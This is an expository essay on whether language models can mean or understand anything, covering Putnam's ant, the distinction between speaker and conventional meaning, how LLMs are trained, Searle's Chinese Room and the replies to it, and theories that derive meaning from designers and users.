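# Whether Artificial Systems Can Mean or Understand Anything, and What Would Make It So

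## What the question asks

Philosophers of language and mind ask whether an artificial system can mean or understand anything. This involves asking what makes a mark, a sound or a state inside a machine stand for something beyond itself, and whether this happens in computers. Descartes could imagine a machine that uttered words, but not one that arranged them into a sensible answer to whatever anyone said to it (Millière and Buckner, *The Philosophy of Language Models*, 2026). Language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now produce such answers on almost any topic. This does not settle the question, because the answers might have meaning only because readers interpret them.

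The philosopher Hilary Putnam gave a famous illustration of the problem in *Reason, Truth and History* (1981). Its first chapter, *Brains in a vat*, begins with an ant crawling over a patch of sand. By chance, the ant's track curves and crosses itself until it looks like a caricature of Winston Churchill. Putnam thought most people would say, after a little reflection, that the ant has not drawn Churchill, because it has never seen him, or even a picture of him, and did not intend to depict him.

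So likeness is not enough to make one thing depict another. Words don't need likeness either, since the name "Churchill" looks nothing like the man. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Brain in a Vat Argument* describes the condition Putnam used instead, a "causal constraint" under which a term refers to an object only if there is an appropriate causal connection between the two. The word "appropriate" matters because not every causal connection is enough. If Churchill had walked along the beach, he would have caused footprints, but they would not be words for him.

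Suppose someone asks a language model which mammals fly, and it prints "Bats are mammals that can fly." The model has never met a bat, just as the ant had never met Churchill. But unlike the ant's track, the model's sentence has a causal connection to its subject, because people watched bats and wrote about them, and engineers trained the model on what they wrote. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out in *The Vector Grounding Problem* that people also learn about quarks and ancient cities through long chains of books, instruments and other people's testimony, though people do not depend on such chains for everything, as a model trained only on text does. The dispute is over whether the model's causal connection is an appropriate one. Whether the model has intentions is a separate dispute. The ant lacks both the connection and the intention, so intuitions about the ant cannot show which of the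 two it needed.

### Four questions about one sentence

"Does the machine mean it?" runs together several questions that have different answers in familiar cases.

1. Does the string "Bats are mammals that can fly" have its ordinary English meaning when a model prints it? This concerns conventional meaning, which is what words mean in a language, whoever uses them.
2. Does the machine mean anything by the string? What someone intends to get across with certain words on a certain occasion is speaker meaning.
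3. Is any state inside the machine about bats?
4. Does the machine understand the sentence? To understand is to grasp what words or things mean, and philosophers disagree about whether this takes consciousness, certain abilities or internal representations.

Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, take up only the question about the string, and they use a case without machines to separate it from speaker meaning. A doctor accidentally texts a nurse "Don't forget the test at 4pm," a message meant for a child at school. The nurse carries out a test on a patient at four. The doctor had a school test in mind, yet the nurse can fairly claim to have followed the instruction, and Stone and Stojnić think it would be bizarre to tell the nurse that the message had no meaning. Conversely, a guest who kicks a spouse under the table at eleven o'clock may mean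 that it is time to go home, though no language assigns that meaning to a kick.

Having internal states that represent something is different from both kinds of meaning. A printing press can print a thousand copies of a book on bats though no part of the press is about bats. A frog has no sentences, but flies trigger a state in its brain that guides its tongue, and many philosophers would say that this state represents flies. Coelho Mollo and Millière caution that a system could have internal states with content and still have no mind, no consciousness and no understanding of language. Understanding also does not require an utterance, since someone who reads the bat sentence silently can understand it without meaning anything by it.

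Not everyone accepts that the questions separate so cleanly for a chatbot. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that a string's meaning depends on the intentions behind it. "Bat" can mean a flying mammal or a piece of sports equipment, and they hold that the speaker's intention settles which it means on a given occasion. They extend this point to all words. If they are right and the machine has no intentions, its strings have no meaning either. Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, argues the opposite. He holds that a model's outputs may be meaningful even if the model fails every test for having mental states about things, because linguistic meaning depends on a language that already exists. The doctor's message gives Grindrod some support, since the words kept a meaning that the doctor did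 not have in mind. But the doctor did intend to write English to somebody, and a critic can say that this intention was enough to give the words their meaning.

### Aboutness, borrowed and unborrowed

The general term for being about something is intentionality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* credits Franz Brentano with bringing the idea into philosophy in the late nineteenth century, and applies it first to mental states and then to the words and pictures people use to convey them. The word misleads newcomers because it has no special connection to intending to do something. A belief that bats fly, a fear of bats and a map of bat caves all have intentionality, though none of them is an intention.

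The content of such a state or sentence is what it is about and how it represents that thing. Its content allows it to be correct or incorrect. A poor portrait of Churchill can get his chin wrong, but the ant's track cannot, because it is not a portrait of him. Reference is narrower than content, and is the relation between a word or internal state and the thing it picks out. In the running example, "bats" refers to bats, while the whole sentence has the content that bats are mammals that can fly, which is true.

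A road sign with a leaping deer on it is about deer, and it can be wrong, for example if the deer have left the valley. But it is about deer only because a highway authority put it up to warn of them and drivers read it that way. Philosophers call this derived intentionality. A driver's belief that deer cross here seems to be about deer without anyone having to interpret it or assign it a meaning. If so, the belief has original intentionality, which some writers call intrinsic. Philosophers disagree about whether anything, people included, has original intentionality.

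Semantics describes what expressions mean, such as the fact that "bat" in English means a kind of animal. Metasemantics explains why they have those meanings, including what about English speakers makes it so. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Meaning* treats these as two sorts of theory with different jobs, although each limits which versions of the other are plausible. Most of the argument about machines is metasemantic. People agree on what "Bats are mammals that can fly" means in English, but they disagree about the conditions under which a particular string or state means that, and whether a language model meets those conditions.

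### How a language model produces the sentence

A language model is a neural network, a very large calculation whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called weights. When a user types "Which mammals fly?", software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a number. Frequency determines where the text is cut. One common method, byte pair encoding, starts from single characters and repeatedly merges sequences that often occur together. Hattiangadi and Schoubye observe that the resulting tokens need not match the smallest meaningful parts of a language.

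The model then maps each token to a vector, a list of numbers that can be treated as a position in a space with many dimensions. At this stage, a token gets the same vector whatever text it appears in. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. At each layer, a mechanism called attention mixes into each vector some information from other tokens in the text, weighted by how relevant they are. By the later layers, the vector for a word reflects its context. *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (Schüle, 2024) gives the example of "play", which ends up with different vectors in "the children play" and "theatrical play". The vectors that the network computes along the way are called its activations.

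Hattiangadi and Schoubye write that a model encodes "bat" in the same vector whichever sort of bat is in question, and they count this among the reasons a model could not intend one sort and not the other. Their claim about the encoding is true of the entry vector, but the later vectors change with context. This correction does not affect their further argument that a set of vectors, like a set of ink marks, allows any number of interpretations, so a vector that changes with context still needs something to make it about animals.

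From the vector at the end of the text the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given all the tokens so far. Software draws one, usually a likely one, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again on the longer text. The probability of a whole sentence is the product of these steps. If each word were one token, then, leaving the user's question out of the notation:

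P(Bats can fly) = P(Bats) × P(can | Bats) × P(fly | Bats can)

Here the vertical bar means "given". Because the draw is partly random, asking the same question again can produce a differently worded answer, and sometimes a false one.

The weights come from training. In pre-training, the model predicts each next token in text from websites, books and computer code, often trillions of words. An algorithm compares each prediction with the actual next token and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. Millière and Buckner describe the resulting base model as a capable completion engine that is hardly useful for conversation. If someone asks it which mammals fly, it might respond with more quiz questions. In fine-tuning, developers train it further on chosen examples of requests and good responses, and then on answers that people have ranked. This makes the favoured kind of answer (helpful,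 honest and harmless) more probable. In another stage, the most advanced models learn to write out steps of reasoning before they answer.

Writers disagree about whether fine-tuning affects meaning. Schüle thinks it mostly controls a model's output and barely changes its semantic capacities, and points to early GPT models that handled meaning in much the same way without it. Coelho Mollo and Millière think it can matter a great deal, because it favours internal states that help the model give accurate answers, and accuracy depends on how the world is. These views may conflict less than they seem to, because Schüle's is about what the model can do with language and theirs is about what its states are for, and a part's purpose can change while its workings stay nearly the same.

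Many chatbots now also search the web, keep notes and run programs. Coelho Mollo and Millière ask whether the content in such a system would belong to the base model, some planning component, or the whole system over time. There is no agreed answer, so it is unclear what "the machine" refers to in the four questions above.

### Why "it only predicts the next token" is not an answer

One shortcut is to argue that because developers trained the model to predict tokens, predicting tokens is all it does, and so nothing in it concerns bats. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reason this way in one part of their case. They write that "from start to finish, LLMs are trained to predict tokens", and infer that any implicit beliefs a model has are about statistical correlations between tokens.

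Millière and Buckner call the general pattern the redescription fallacy and find two mistakes in it. The first is that it leaves out fine-tuning, which trains the model for things other than matching the next token of a corpus. Hattiangadi and Schoubye would reply that fine-tuning works in much the same way as pre-training. This reply is reasonable when the model is trained to imitate sample answers, but weaker when people rank its answers, because the aim is then an output that people prefer, which need not match any existing text. The second mistake is more serious, because it would remain even if models were only pre-trained. A training objective is the standard by which an algorithm adjusted the weights, and it does not describe what the adjusted weights do. Similarly, natural selection favours whatever leaves more descendants, but an explanation of what an eye does has to mention light.

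To continue "The keys to the cabinet" with "are" and not "is", a model has to respond to "keys" and disregard the nearer word "cabinet". Nobody gave it that rule, yet Millière and Buckner report experiments in which researchers erased the information about singular and plural from a model's activations, and the model got worse at matching verbs to subjects. The model's objective was to predict the next token, and it met that objective partly by keeping track of grammatical number.

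None of this shows that a model keeps track of bats, since bats, unlike grammatical number, are not a feature of text. Millière and Buckner accept that the training data and the objective plausibly limit what a model can learn to represent. But we can't infer from the objective alone either that a model represents something or that it doesn't. We have to examine the trained model to learn what its states do, and we need a theory of what it takes for a state to be about something to tell whether those states are about anything.

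### Where the meaning might come from

Two candidates come up most often. One is the maker's purpose, as with the road sign. It works well for a bank's form letter, whose designers decided what each sentence should tell the customer. Stone and Stojnić doubt that it extends to chatbots, because no designer chose the content of a particular output, such as the sentence about bats. The other candidate is the physical nature of the thing, meaning the causal powers of whatever produces the marks, whether a brain or a chip. The shape of the marks can't be what matters, or the ant would have drawn Churchill. John Searle relied on causal powers in his Chinese Room, a thought experiment meant to show that running a program never produces understanding.

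Philosophers have proposed several other sources of meaning. A state might be about bats because evolution or training kept it for carrying information about bats. The word "bats" might refer to bats, whoever or whatever produces it, because English speakers have long used it that way. On another view, a word's meaning lies in its conceptual role, such as the way "bat" connects with "mammal", "wing" and "cave" in inference. Others hold that words connect to the world only through a body or conscious experience, which is one response to what philosophers call the grounding problem.

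These candidates do not all explain the same thing. A community's usage could give the printed string its meaning even if the machine's internal states had no content. A history of training could give those states some content without the machine understanding any words.

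## Searle's case that running a program never produces understanding

The American philosopher John Searle (1932–2025) devised the Chinese Room in response to programs that answered questions about short stories. Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale wrote these programs in the 1970s, giving them a "script", a store of information about what usually happens in, say, a restaurant. In one of Searle's sample stories, a man orders a hamburger, gets it burnt to a crisp and storms out without paying. A program of this kind could answer that the man did not eat the hamburger, although the story doesn't say so. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), Searle writes that enthusiasts claim both that such a machine literally understands the story and that its program explains how people understand stories. He called this view strong AI. He did not object to weak AI, the view that computers are useful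 tools for studying the mind.

Searle tests strong AI by imagining himself doing the computer's work. He knows no Chinese and is locked in a room with a batch of Chinese writing. He then receives a second batch, with rules in English for matching its symbols to those in the first, and a third, with more rules for choosing which symbols to hand back. The rules identify every symbol by its shape alone. Unknown to him, the people outside call the three batches the script, the story and the questions. They call the rules the program and the symbols he hands back the answers. Eventually his answers are as good as a native speaker's. If the people outside ask in Chinese which mammals fly, he can follow the rules and hand back the Chinese for "Bats are mammals that can fly" without realizing that the question is about animals.

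The people outside the room also give Searle stories and questions in English, which he answers in the usual way. To them, his answers in both languages look equally good, yet he says he understands the English and not a word of the Chinese. When he handles the Chinese, he does everything that a computer running the program would do. The computer has nothing that he lacks, so he concludes that it doesn't understand Chinese either. He says its understanding is zero, whereas his own understanding of German is partial. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) criticises the choice of Chinese as a Western bias, since Chinese has 1.3 billion native speakers, but the thought experiment could use any language that the man in the room can't read.

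The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* traces the idea of carrying out a program by hand to Alan Turing, who in 1948 described a "paper machine" for chess whose operator follows written steps and need not know the game. Searle added the question of what the operator understands. The encyclopedia gives his argument in three steps. If strong AI is true, some program gives an understanding of Chinese to anything that runs it. Searle could run any program for Chinese without coming to understand Chinese. So strong AI is false. One exception is enough because the claim covers anything that runs the program.

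### The argument in premises

Searle (1990), in *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?*, set out a more ambitious version with three premises, which he called axioms:

1. Programs are formal, or syntactic.
2. Minds have mental contents, or semantics.
3. Syntax alone neither amounts to semantics nor is enough to produce it.

He concluded that a program alone neither amounts to a mind nor is enough to produce one.

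Searle calls programs "formal" because their rules respond only to the form of the symbols. A rule might make a machine print a 0, move one square to the left and erase a 1, and it works the same way whether the digits record a payroll or a chess position. He offers the second premise as a reminder of something obvious, that thoughts are about things. A thought about an election, for example, is about the election. Nearly all the dispute is over the third premise, which the Chinese room is meant to support.

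The philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland, who approach the mind through neuroscience, replied in the same issue of *Scientific American* with *Could a Machine Think?* (1990). They estimate that 90 percent of the support for Searle's conclusion comes from his third premise, and they accuse him of begging the question. The researchers he attacks are betting that the right arrangement of syntax, suitably connected to inputs and outputs, would produce mental states, and Searle's premise assumes that it would not.

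Searle answered that the premise is a logical truth, and he supported it with an argument that doesn't depend on anyone's ignorance of Chinese. Suppose the man gets bored and treats the symbols as moves in a chess game, while a woman looking through the window takes them for stock-market predictions. The same shuffling fits all these readings, and Searle sees nothing in it that favours the Chinese one. Nissani (2025) similarly argues in *Large Language Models Understanding* that an "inherent ambiguity barrier" stops today's language models from tying words to definite concepts, and so from understanding their own dialogues. Such arguments show at most that symbols considered in isolation have no fixed meaning. A real machine also has a history, users and perhaps sensors, any of which might favour one reading.

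Formal rules also do not make a program's symbols meaningless. The philosopher Georges Rey, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, points out that the symbols can have meanings even though the rules do not mention them. A typesetter can follow a rule about the letters b, a and t that makes no reference to animals, and the printed word still means an animal. David Chalmers parodies Searle's argument: recipes are syntactic, syntax is not sufficient for crumbliness, and cakes are crumbly, so following a recipe is not sufficient for making a cake. The conclusion does not follow because baking is a physical process, as is running a program.

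Searle responds with a dilemma. If "program" means an abstract pattern, it has no causal powers. If it means the pattern together with the hardware, the hardware may well have causal powers, but that doesn't help defenders of strong AI, who say the hardware doesn't matter. This overlooks a third possibility. A program makes some physical states of a machine lead to others, and machines built of different materials can share that pattern of causes and effects. Many of Searle's opponents think this pattern is what matters to having a mind. Searle's premises don't logically rule out their view. To rule it out, he needs the Chinese room example to show that a system with the right pattern can still lack understanding.

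### What Searle thinks brains have

Searle said that machines can think, because brains are machines and they think. He did not believe that only living things can understand, but he held that understanding is a biological phenomenon caused by brains, a position he called biological naturalism. He modeled this on thirst, certain kinds of which occur when particular neurons fire in the hypothalamus, a region at the base of the brain, under the influence of a substance called angiotensin II.

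Searle inferred from the premise that brains cause minds that anything else that causes a mind must have causal powers at least equal to a brain's, just as an electric engine must match a petrol engine's output to drive a car as fast. Silicon might have those powers, and so might whatever Martians have in their heads. He considered this an empirical question, like whether something with a different chemistry from chlorophyll could carry out photosynthesis.

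Searle thought that a computer model of a brain understanding Chinese would not itself understand Chinese. A model of burning petrol won't move a car, however exact it is, and a model of digestion won't digest a pizza.

These examples are correct, but others suggest that a simulation can sometimes be the real thing. An artificial heart pumps real blood, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy asks whether it simulates a heart or is a heart made of something else. Chalmers proposes that a simulation of a thing is also an instance of it when being that sort of thing depends only on how a system's parts are organised. Digestion fails this test because it needs chemicals acting on food. Searle and his opponents disagree about whether understanding passes, so the pizza example illustrates his view but gives no independent reason to accept it.

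Searle's requirement that an artificial mind have causal powers equal to the brain's has a similar problem. Churchland and Churchland note that a brain has the power to smell bad when it rots and to harbour slow viruses, and no artificial mind needs those. Only the relevant powers count. If these are whatever powers produce understanding, the requirement is empty, since anything that understands has what it takes to understand. Searle admitted that his inference to the requirement was trivial. To exclude computers, he needs to describe the relevant powers without mentioning understanding.

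If the brain's powers to produce understanding are biochemical, computers lack them, but Searle did not insist that they are. The Churchlands describe silicon chips, built by Carver Mead's group at the California Institute of Technology, that respond to light and sound much as a retina and a cochlea do, with no neurochemicals. If the powers are instead patterns of signalling, computers could have them too. So far nobody has described the powers in neutral terms and then shown that computers lack them. Searle could still be right that running a program is not enough for understanding, since one can know that without knowing what else is needed. But his view that understanding depends on these powers provides no way to tell which machines would have them.

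### Whether the man is the one who has to understand

Searle had presented the room to AI researchers before he published it, and his 1980 article answers the replies he heard. The systems reply is the best known. Its defenders grant that the man doesn't understand Chinese, but they say the whole system does, meaning the man together with the rule book, the scratch paper and the stock of symbols.

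Searle imagines that the man memorises everything and does all the work in his head, even outdoors, without the room. The whole system is now inside him, but he still doesn't understand Chinese, so Searle concludes that the system doesn't either. Searle also finds it absurd that a person together with bits of paper might understand what the person does not. He warns that the same reasoning would lead us to credit stomachs with understanding, because we can describe a stomach as processing information.

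When Searle has the man memorise the program, he assumes that if a man can't do something, nothing inside him can. Jack Copeland counters that parts of a cricketer's mind solve tensor equations to catch a ball, though few cricketers could solve them on paper. John Haugeland objects that the man has merely implemented another mind's workings, so his failure to share its understanding is irrelevant. Searle had considered whether the man might contain two subsystems, one for English and one for Chinese. He replied that the English one knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only that "squiggle squiggle" comes before "squoggle squoggle". But this describes what the man knows about the Chinese symbols, and the dispute is over whether the subsystem knows anything more.

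The critics are right that the man's failure to understand does not entail that nothing he runs understands. But they have not shown that the system does understand. Searle saw no reason to believe it does, apart from the good answers and the program that produced them, and he disputed that those are enough.

A variant called the virtual mind reply, which Marvin Minsky and others suggested as early as 1980, does not claim that the room itself understands. On this view, a running program can create a new agent distinct from both the operator and the hardware, much as one games console can run a clever character and a stupid one at once. The philosopher David Cole supports this view by considering a full conversation. Schank's programs answered a few questions in the third person, but a program that could pass for a person would also have to answer "How tall are you?" and "What did you have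 for breakfast?" The answers would not describe Searle, and his beliefs and memories would play no part in producing them. The same program might also answer in Korean with different memories and deny knowing any Chinese.

Cole concludes that if running the program creates understanding, it belongs to someone other than the operator. This is plausible, and it damages Searle's argument, which relied on what the operator could report. But it doesn't show that running the program creates any understanding. Characters in a novel also have opinions that their author lacks, and nobody infers from this that they have minds. The physicist Roger Penrose finds it very implausible that a disembodied understanding could exist without affecting the operator's consciousness, especially if the room is the size of India. This objection also relies on intuition, and Cole's case was meant to show that intuitions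 about operators are a poor guide.

### Cameras, copied neurons and other people

Supporters of the robot reply suggest putting the computer in a robot with a camera and moving limbs, so that it can connect its symbols with things, much as most people learn what a hamburger is by seeing and eating one. Searle answered that this concedes his main point, because it adds causal relations with the world to the program. He then imagined himself inside the robot. Some of the Chinese symbols he receives come from the camera, and some of those he hands out move the legs, but he doesn't know this and still only matches shapes.

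The philosopher Jerry Fodor accepted that a program alone is not enough, but he thought Searle's answer to the robot reply failed. A little man in the robot's head may be the wrong sort of link between symbols and hamburgers, but that doesn't show that every link is wrong. Externalists, who hold that meaning depends partly on facts outside the speaker, can go further and argue that if a symbol is about hamburgers because of how it is connected to them, the man doesn't need to know of the connection.

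Searle's official claim, that a program alone is never enough for understanding, still stands after this exchange, and many of his critics now share it. But the claim leaves open whether actual machines understand, because they are never programs alone. A language model came from a particular training process on particular text, and many models now also take in images. Searle's verdict that the robot doesn't understand goes beyond his official claim. It depends on his view that whoever handles a symbol must have access to its meaning, which externalists deny.

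The brain simulator reply supposes a program that copies every neuron firing in a Chinese speaker's brain as the speaker understands a story. Defenders of the reply argue that if we deny that the machine understands, we must also deny that the speaker does. In response, Searle replaced the paper in his Chinese room with water pipes. The man in the room turns valves according to a program, each connection corresponds to a synapse, and Chinese answers come out at the end. Searle thought that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese, because the pipes copy the formal structure of the firings but not their power to produce mental states.

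The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that the man's ignorance no longer counts for much by this point. The argument now rests on a feeling that plumbing can't understand. Zenon Pylyshyn tested that feeling by imagining surgeons who replace a speaker's neurons one at a time with chips that have the same inputs and outputs. He wrote that, on Searle's view, the person would probably keep talking just as before but eventually stop meaning anything by it. The example leaves open whether the speaker would notice the change. A follower of Searle can accept that meaning fades at some point but has no way to say when, which makes the view uncomfortable but doesn't refute it.

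The combination reply puts a simulated brain inside a robot and treats the whole as one system. Searle agreed that anyone would credit such a robot with a mind, but only until they learned that a formal program explained its behaviour. Supporters of the many mansions reply say that future technology may reproduce whatever causal processes matter. Searle's only objection was that this abandons the claim that thinking is computation.

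According to the other minds reply, we judge that other people understand things from what they say and do, so we should judge a computer that does as well in the same way. Searle answered that he was asking what we attribute to people when we say they understand, not how we find out that they do. The distinction is fair, but we still need a way to tell whether something understands. If we met an alien who spoke perfect English, we couldn't rely on shared biology, and it would be rash to withhold judgment until we could examine its body. Searle later tied what programs lack to consciousness, which makes it even harder to detect from outside. *Do Large Language Models Hallucinate Electric Fata Morganas?* (2026) uses the room to mark the limits of symbol manipulation, but adds that genuine understanding in a machine might be indistinguishable from the simulated kind, in which case the room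 can't help anyone tell which kind a machine has.

### The dark room and the gymnasium

The Churchlands agreed with Searle that the room doesn't understand Chinese, but they objected to the conclusion he drew from it. Their parallel argument concerns James Clerk Maxwell's 1864 proposal that light consists of electromagnetic waves. An imagined critic reasons that electricity and magnetism are forces, that the essential property of light is luminance, and that forces alone are not enough for luminance. To prove it, the critic pumps a magnet up and down in a dark room. According to Maxwell, this makes electromagnetic waves, yet the room stays pitch black.

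The critic is wrong because the magnet moves about 10^15 times too slowly to make waves that a human eye can detect. The Churchlands argue that the room might likewise seem empty of meaning only because we know so little about what meaning is. Searle objected that physical causes explain light, while formal symbols have no causal powers to discover. His answer relies on the dilemma about programs and hardware, and it has the same gap.

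The luminous room shows that a scene can seem to lack something that is present, but not that meaning is present in the Chinese Room. Maxwell had a detailed theory that people could use to work out what the magnet would do. Nobody had a comparable theory of meaning in 1990, as the Churchlands acknowledged, and they wanted more research before either side claimed victory.

Paul and Patricia Churchland thought that neural networks escape Searle's argument because they transform lists of numbers, whereas a traditional program follows explicit rules for rearranging symbols. On their view, handling symbols is at most a skill a network may learn. Searle replied with the Chinese gym, a hall full of English speakers who each do the work of one node or connection in a network. Together they produce correct answers in Chinese, but none of them understands a word of it. He added that a single worker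 can compute, one step at a time, anything that many can compute in parallel, so the original room already covered the case. A 1961 science-fiction story by the Soviet writer Anatoly Dneprov has much the same set-up. In it, 1,400 mathematics students in a stadium discover the next day that they have translated a sentence from Portuguese.

The Churchlands made two objections to the gym. First, no single neuron understands English either, so the ignorance of each worker doesn't show that the whole gym lacks understanding. Second, a gym is far too small. A brain has 10^11 neurons with about 10^3 connections each, so a faithful copy would need at least 10^14 people, the population of over 10,000 Earths. If a working copy were built on that scale, the Churchlands would assume by default that it thinks.

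Copeland drew a further objection from Searle's own distinction between simulating something and duplicating it. If a simulation can lack properties of the thing it simulates, then a man who simulates a network may fail to understand Chinese even though the network understands it. This objection blocks Searle's argument for brains, and perhaps for chips built like brains. It is less effective for a language model, because the model's network is already a program running on ordinary computer hardware. A man who did its arithmetic would be running the same program, not simulating a different kind of object. Searle's argument therefore applies to language models, whether or not it is sound.

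Nonzero's *Yes, AIs ‘understand’ things* argues that language models undermine Searle's argument for another reason. Searle's rule book converts one string of shapes into another with nothing in between, whereas a language model produces its answers using a map made of vectors, in which "shoe" lies nearer to "boot" than to "tree". Language models do differ from Schank's programs in this way, but Searle allowed his man "any formal program you like". Someone could write the map into the rule book as a list of numbers, and the man would see only more numbers. His ignorance doesn't settle whether the map gives the words meaning, which is a question for a theory of meaning.

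### A language model worked by hand

Searle's man handles slips of paper at a pace the reader can picture. To run a language model instead, he would need a list of its weights and instructions for multiplying and adding. Assume about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, for each weight and each token. A model with 100 billion weights then takes 200 billion operations to produce one token. At one operation a second, day and night:

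200,000,000,000 operations ÷ 31,557,600 seconds in a year ≈ 6,340 years

If each word and the full stop is one token, "Bats are mammals that can fly." has seven tokens and takes about 44,000 years to produce, not counting the time spent on the question. Memorising the system, as Searle suggested, would be no easier, since just reading through the weights once, at one per second, takes nearly 3,200 years.

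These figures give us less reason to trust the man's testimony. He would see only numbers while doing the arithmetic, never a Chinese character, and after a full working life he would have completed less than one percent of the work for the first token. If the process involved any understanding, we would have no reason to expect him to notice it. His position is like a neuron's, and Searle's argument relies on what he says about the whole system.

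Daniel Dennett thinks the room's slowness matters, because a creature that can't react to its surroundings in time is not intelligent in any practical sense. Tim Maudlin disagrees that slowness rules out understanding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy supports him with an example: if aliens processed information a thousand times faster than people do, that would not show that people fail to understand their own languages. Maudlin seems right about understanding, even if a creature needs speed to survive. Steven Pinker makes the more modest claim that the room slows the computation so much that people no longer think of it as understanding, whether or not it is. A computer that prints fifty tokens a second works 10^13 times faster than the man in the room, a gap not far short of the one that keeps the Churchlands' magnet from producing visible light.

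The gym removes most of the delay. Eight billion people, each doing one operation a second, would need 25 seconds for a token and about three minutes for the sentence about bats, ignoring the time it takes to pass numbers around. Many readers will still doubt that humanity as a whole has understood anything about bats, so slowness alone doesn't explain the doubt. The doubt may be justified, or it may come from the habit of looking for understanding in individual people. That habit is natural when we picture a gym, but it would mislead us if we applied it to the neurons in a brain. The thought experiment doesn't show which explanation is right.

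*A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) attributes the deadlock between Searle and his critics to their failure to define understanding. They argue over who or what in the room understands, but without a definition Searle can always say that a proposed candidate does not really understand. The paper also points out that the rule book needs a method for addition, because a Chinese speaker might ask for the sum of any two numbers, such as 7,823 and 4,567, and no finite list of ready-made answers could cover them all. The book is therefore more than the phrase book that many readers picture, although Searle would say that carrying out the method still falls short of thinking about numbers.

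Searle also thought he did not need to define understanding, because he could rely on clear cases, such as that people understand English and adding machines understand nothing. That was reasonable when his target was a program with a script about restaurants. But people who know exactly how a language model works disagree about whether it understands, so neither side can treat it as a clear case.

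## The view that machines borrow their meaning from makers, authors and users

Searle didn't deny that people can give meaning to what a computer prints, but he thought that whatever intentionality computers seem to have is in the minds of the people who program them, use them and interpret their output. Someone who believes in derived meaning can agree, and add that this is why the machine's sentence about bats really is about them, and true, just as a road sign is about deer, whether or not the machine understands anything. It is harder to say which people the meaning comes from, since many people contribute to a language model and none of them wrote the sentence.

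### How a job makes a state right or wrong

A clock that shows four o'clock at ten to four is wrong because people made it to show the time and use it for that. Its physics doesn't account for the error, since a fast clock obeys the laws of mechanics as strictly as an accurate one. Similarly, a map is wrong if it shows a bridge where there is only a ford, and a calculator is wrong if it shows 11 for 7 + 5. People gave these things a purpose, which sets a standard they can fail to meet. Nobody gave a footprint a purpose, so it can't be wrong about the foot that made it.

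A machine's job can cover cases that nobody considered. There are 90 million eight-digit numbers, which make 8.1 × 10^15 ordered pairs that someone could multiply on a calculator. The engineers can't have thought about more than a tiny fraction of these pairs. Yet the calculator's answer is right or wrong for every one, because the engineers intended it to follow a rule that covers them all.

Philosophers of technology disagree about how far such functions depend on a designer. In *The Design Stance and Its Artefacts*, Vermaas, Carrara and colleagues (2010) start from Daniel Dennett's "design stance", in which we predict what a thing will do by assuming that its parts perform their functions. Someone who knows what each part of a radio is for can predict the radio's behaviour without working through the physics. Vermaas and colleagues find two versions of this stance in Dennett's writing.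 In one we only assign functions to the parts, while in the other we also assume that a rational designer chose those functions. They argue that people take both attitudes to artifacts, citing research in engineering, psychology and archaeology.

Malfunction is a reason to appeal to people's intentions. The philosopher Lynne Rudder Baker, whom Vermaas and colleagues discuss, holds that an artifact malfunctions only in relation to what its designers or users intended. A dead radio is broken only because somebody meant it to receive broadcasts; considered merely as metal and plastic, it has nothing wrong with it.

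But designers don't always determine what an object is for. Dennett's examples include an old flat-iron that someone buys as a doorstop and a mainframe computer that someone uses to anchor a boat. If the iron won't heat up, it is not a faulty doorstop, even though its maker meant it to heat. Baker's account allows for this because it mentions users as well as designers, but it then needs a way to decide between them when they disagree. Users can't always decide, because a driver who mistakes the fuel gauge for a clock has misread it rather than given it a new function.

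Accidents also cause trouble. Suppose a chemist who wants a strong glue makes a weak one, and a colleague puts it on the back of paper notes. The glue gets its job after it is invented, and from then on a batch that sticks too hard is defective. Other features never get a job. The owner of a mechanical clock may learn to tell from its tick when the spring needs winding, though the tick is only a side effect of the mechanism. If the tick stays steady while the spring runs down, the owner will wrongly conclude that the clock doesn't need winding, but it would be odd to call the tick incorrect.

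A language model is like all of these at once. Its developers set up the training and find out afterwards what the model can do, and customers use it in ways the developers didn't foresee.

### Who the creator is

Engineers gave the network the task of predicting text during pre-training. If that is its job, "Bats are mammals that can fly" is correct when it is a likely continuation of the preceding text. "Bats are birds" would have been just as correct if most people had written that.

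The company that sells the chatbot wants more than this, so it trained the model further to give honest and helpful answers. By that standard, the sentence is correct only if bats can fly. But a games studio might license the same weights for a character who tells children absurd things about animals. The same string from the same network would then serve a different purpose, and it wouldn't matter whether it was true.

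The people who produced the training text gave "bat" its meanings when they wrote about caves or cricket, with no thought of the model. If the printed sentence takes its meaning from them, it is about bats regardless of what the engineers or the company wanted. It would still be about bats if the company went bankrupt and a stranger found the model running on an abandoned server.

That leaves the user, whose question about mammals makes only one sense of "bats" relevant. Hattiangadi and Schoubye agree that this is why readers settle on the animal, and add that the other reading would make the sentence obviously false and so uninformative. But they call the result "ersatz meaning". The reader pretends that a competent English speaker produced the string, as a walker might with an ant's trail that happened to spell out a sentence. They accept that a reader who took the answer to be about sports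 equipment would not, strictly speaking, have misunderstood it, since there was nothing to misunderstand. Most people would call that a misreading, and a view that finds the meaning in the makers or the authors has the advantage of explaining why.

### Wheeler's appeal to the designers

Wheeler (2025), in *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, attributes the meaning of ChatGPT's output to its designers. He holds that they built it to answer questions with true sentences, and that this purpose makes its sentences true or false and allows its names to refer. He gives the example of his thermostat, which shows that the temperature is 70.3 F. It has no intentions, but its makers designed it to display truths, and it does so when it works. He thinks the same of a printer's warning that its ink is low.

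Nobody at OpenAI had the sentence about bats in mind, but Wheeler uses an example to argue that this need not matter. He and his son are both named Samuel, and he imagines that they share an e-mail account to which their bank sends offers addressed to "SAMUEL". Each message refers to only one of them, though no employee was thinking of either. Wheeler's explanation is that the bank and its customers share standing intentions that the names in such messages pick out particular customers.

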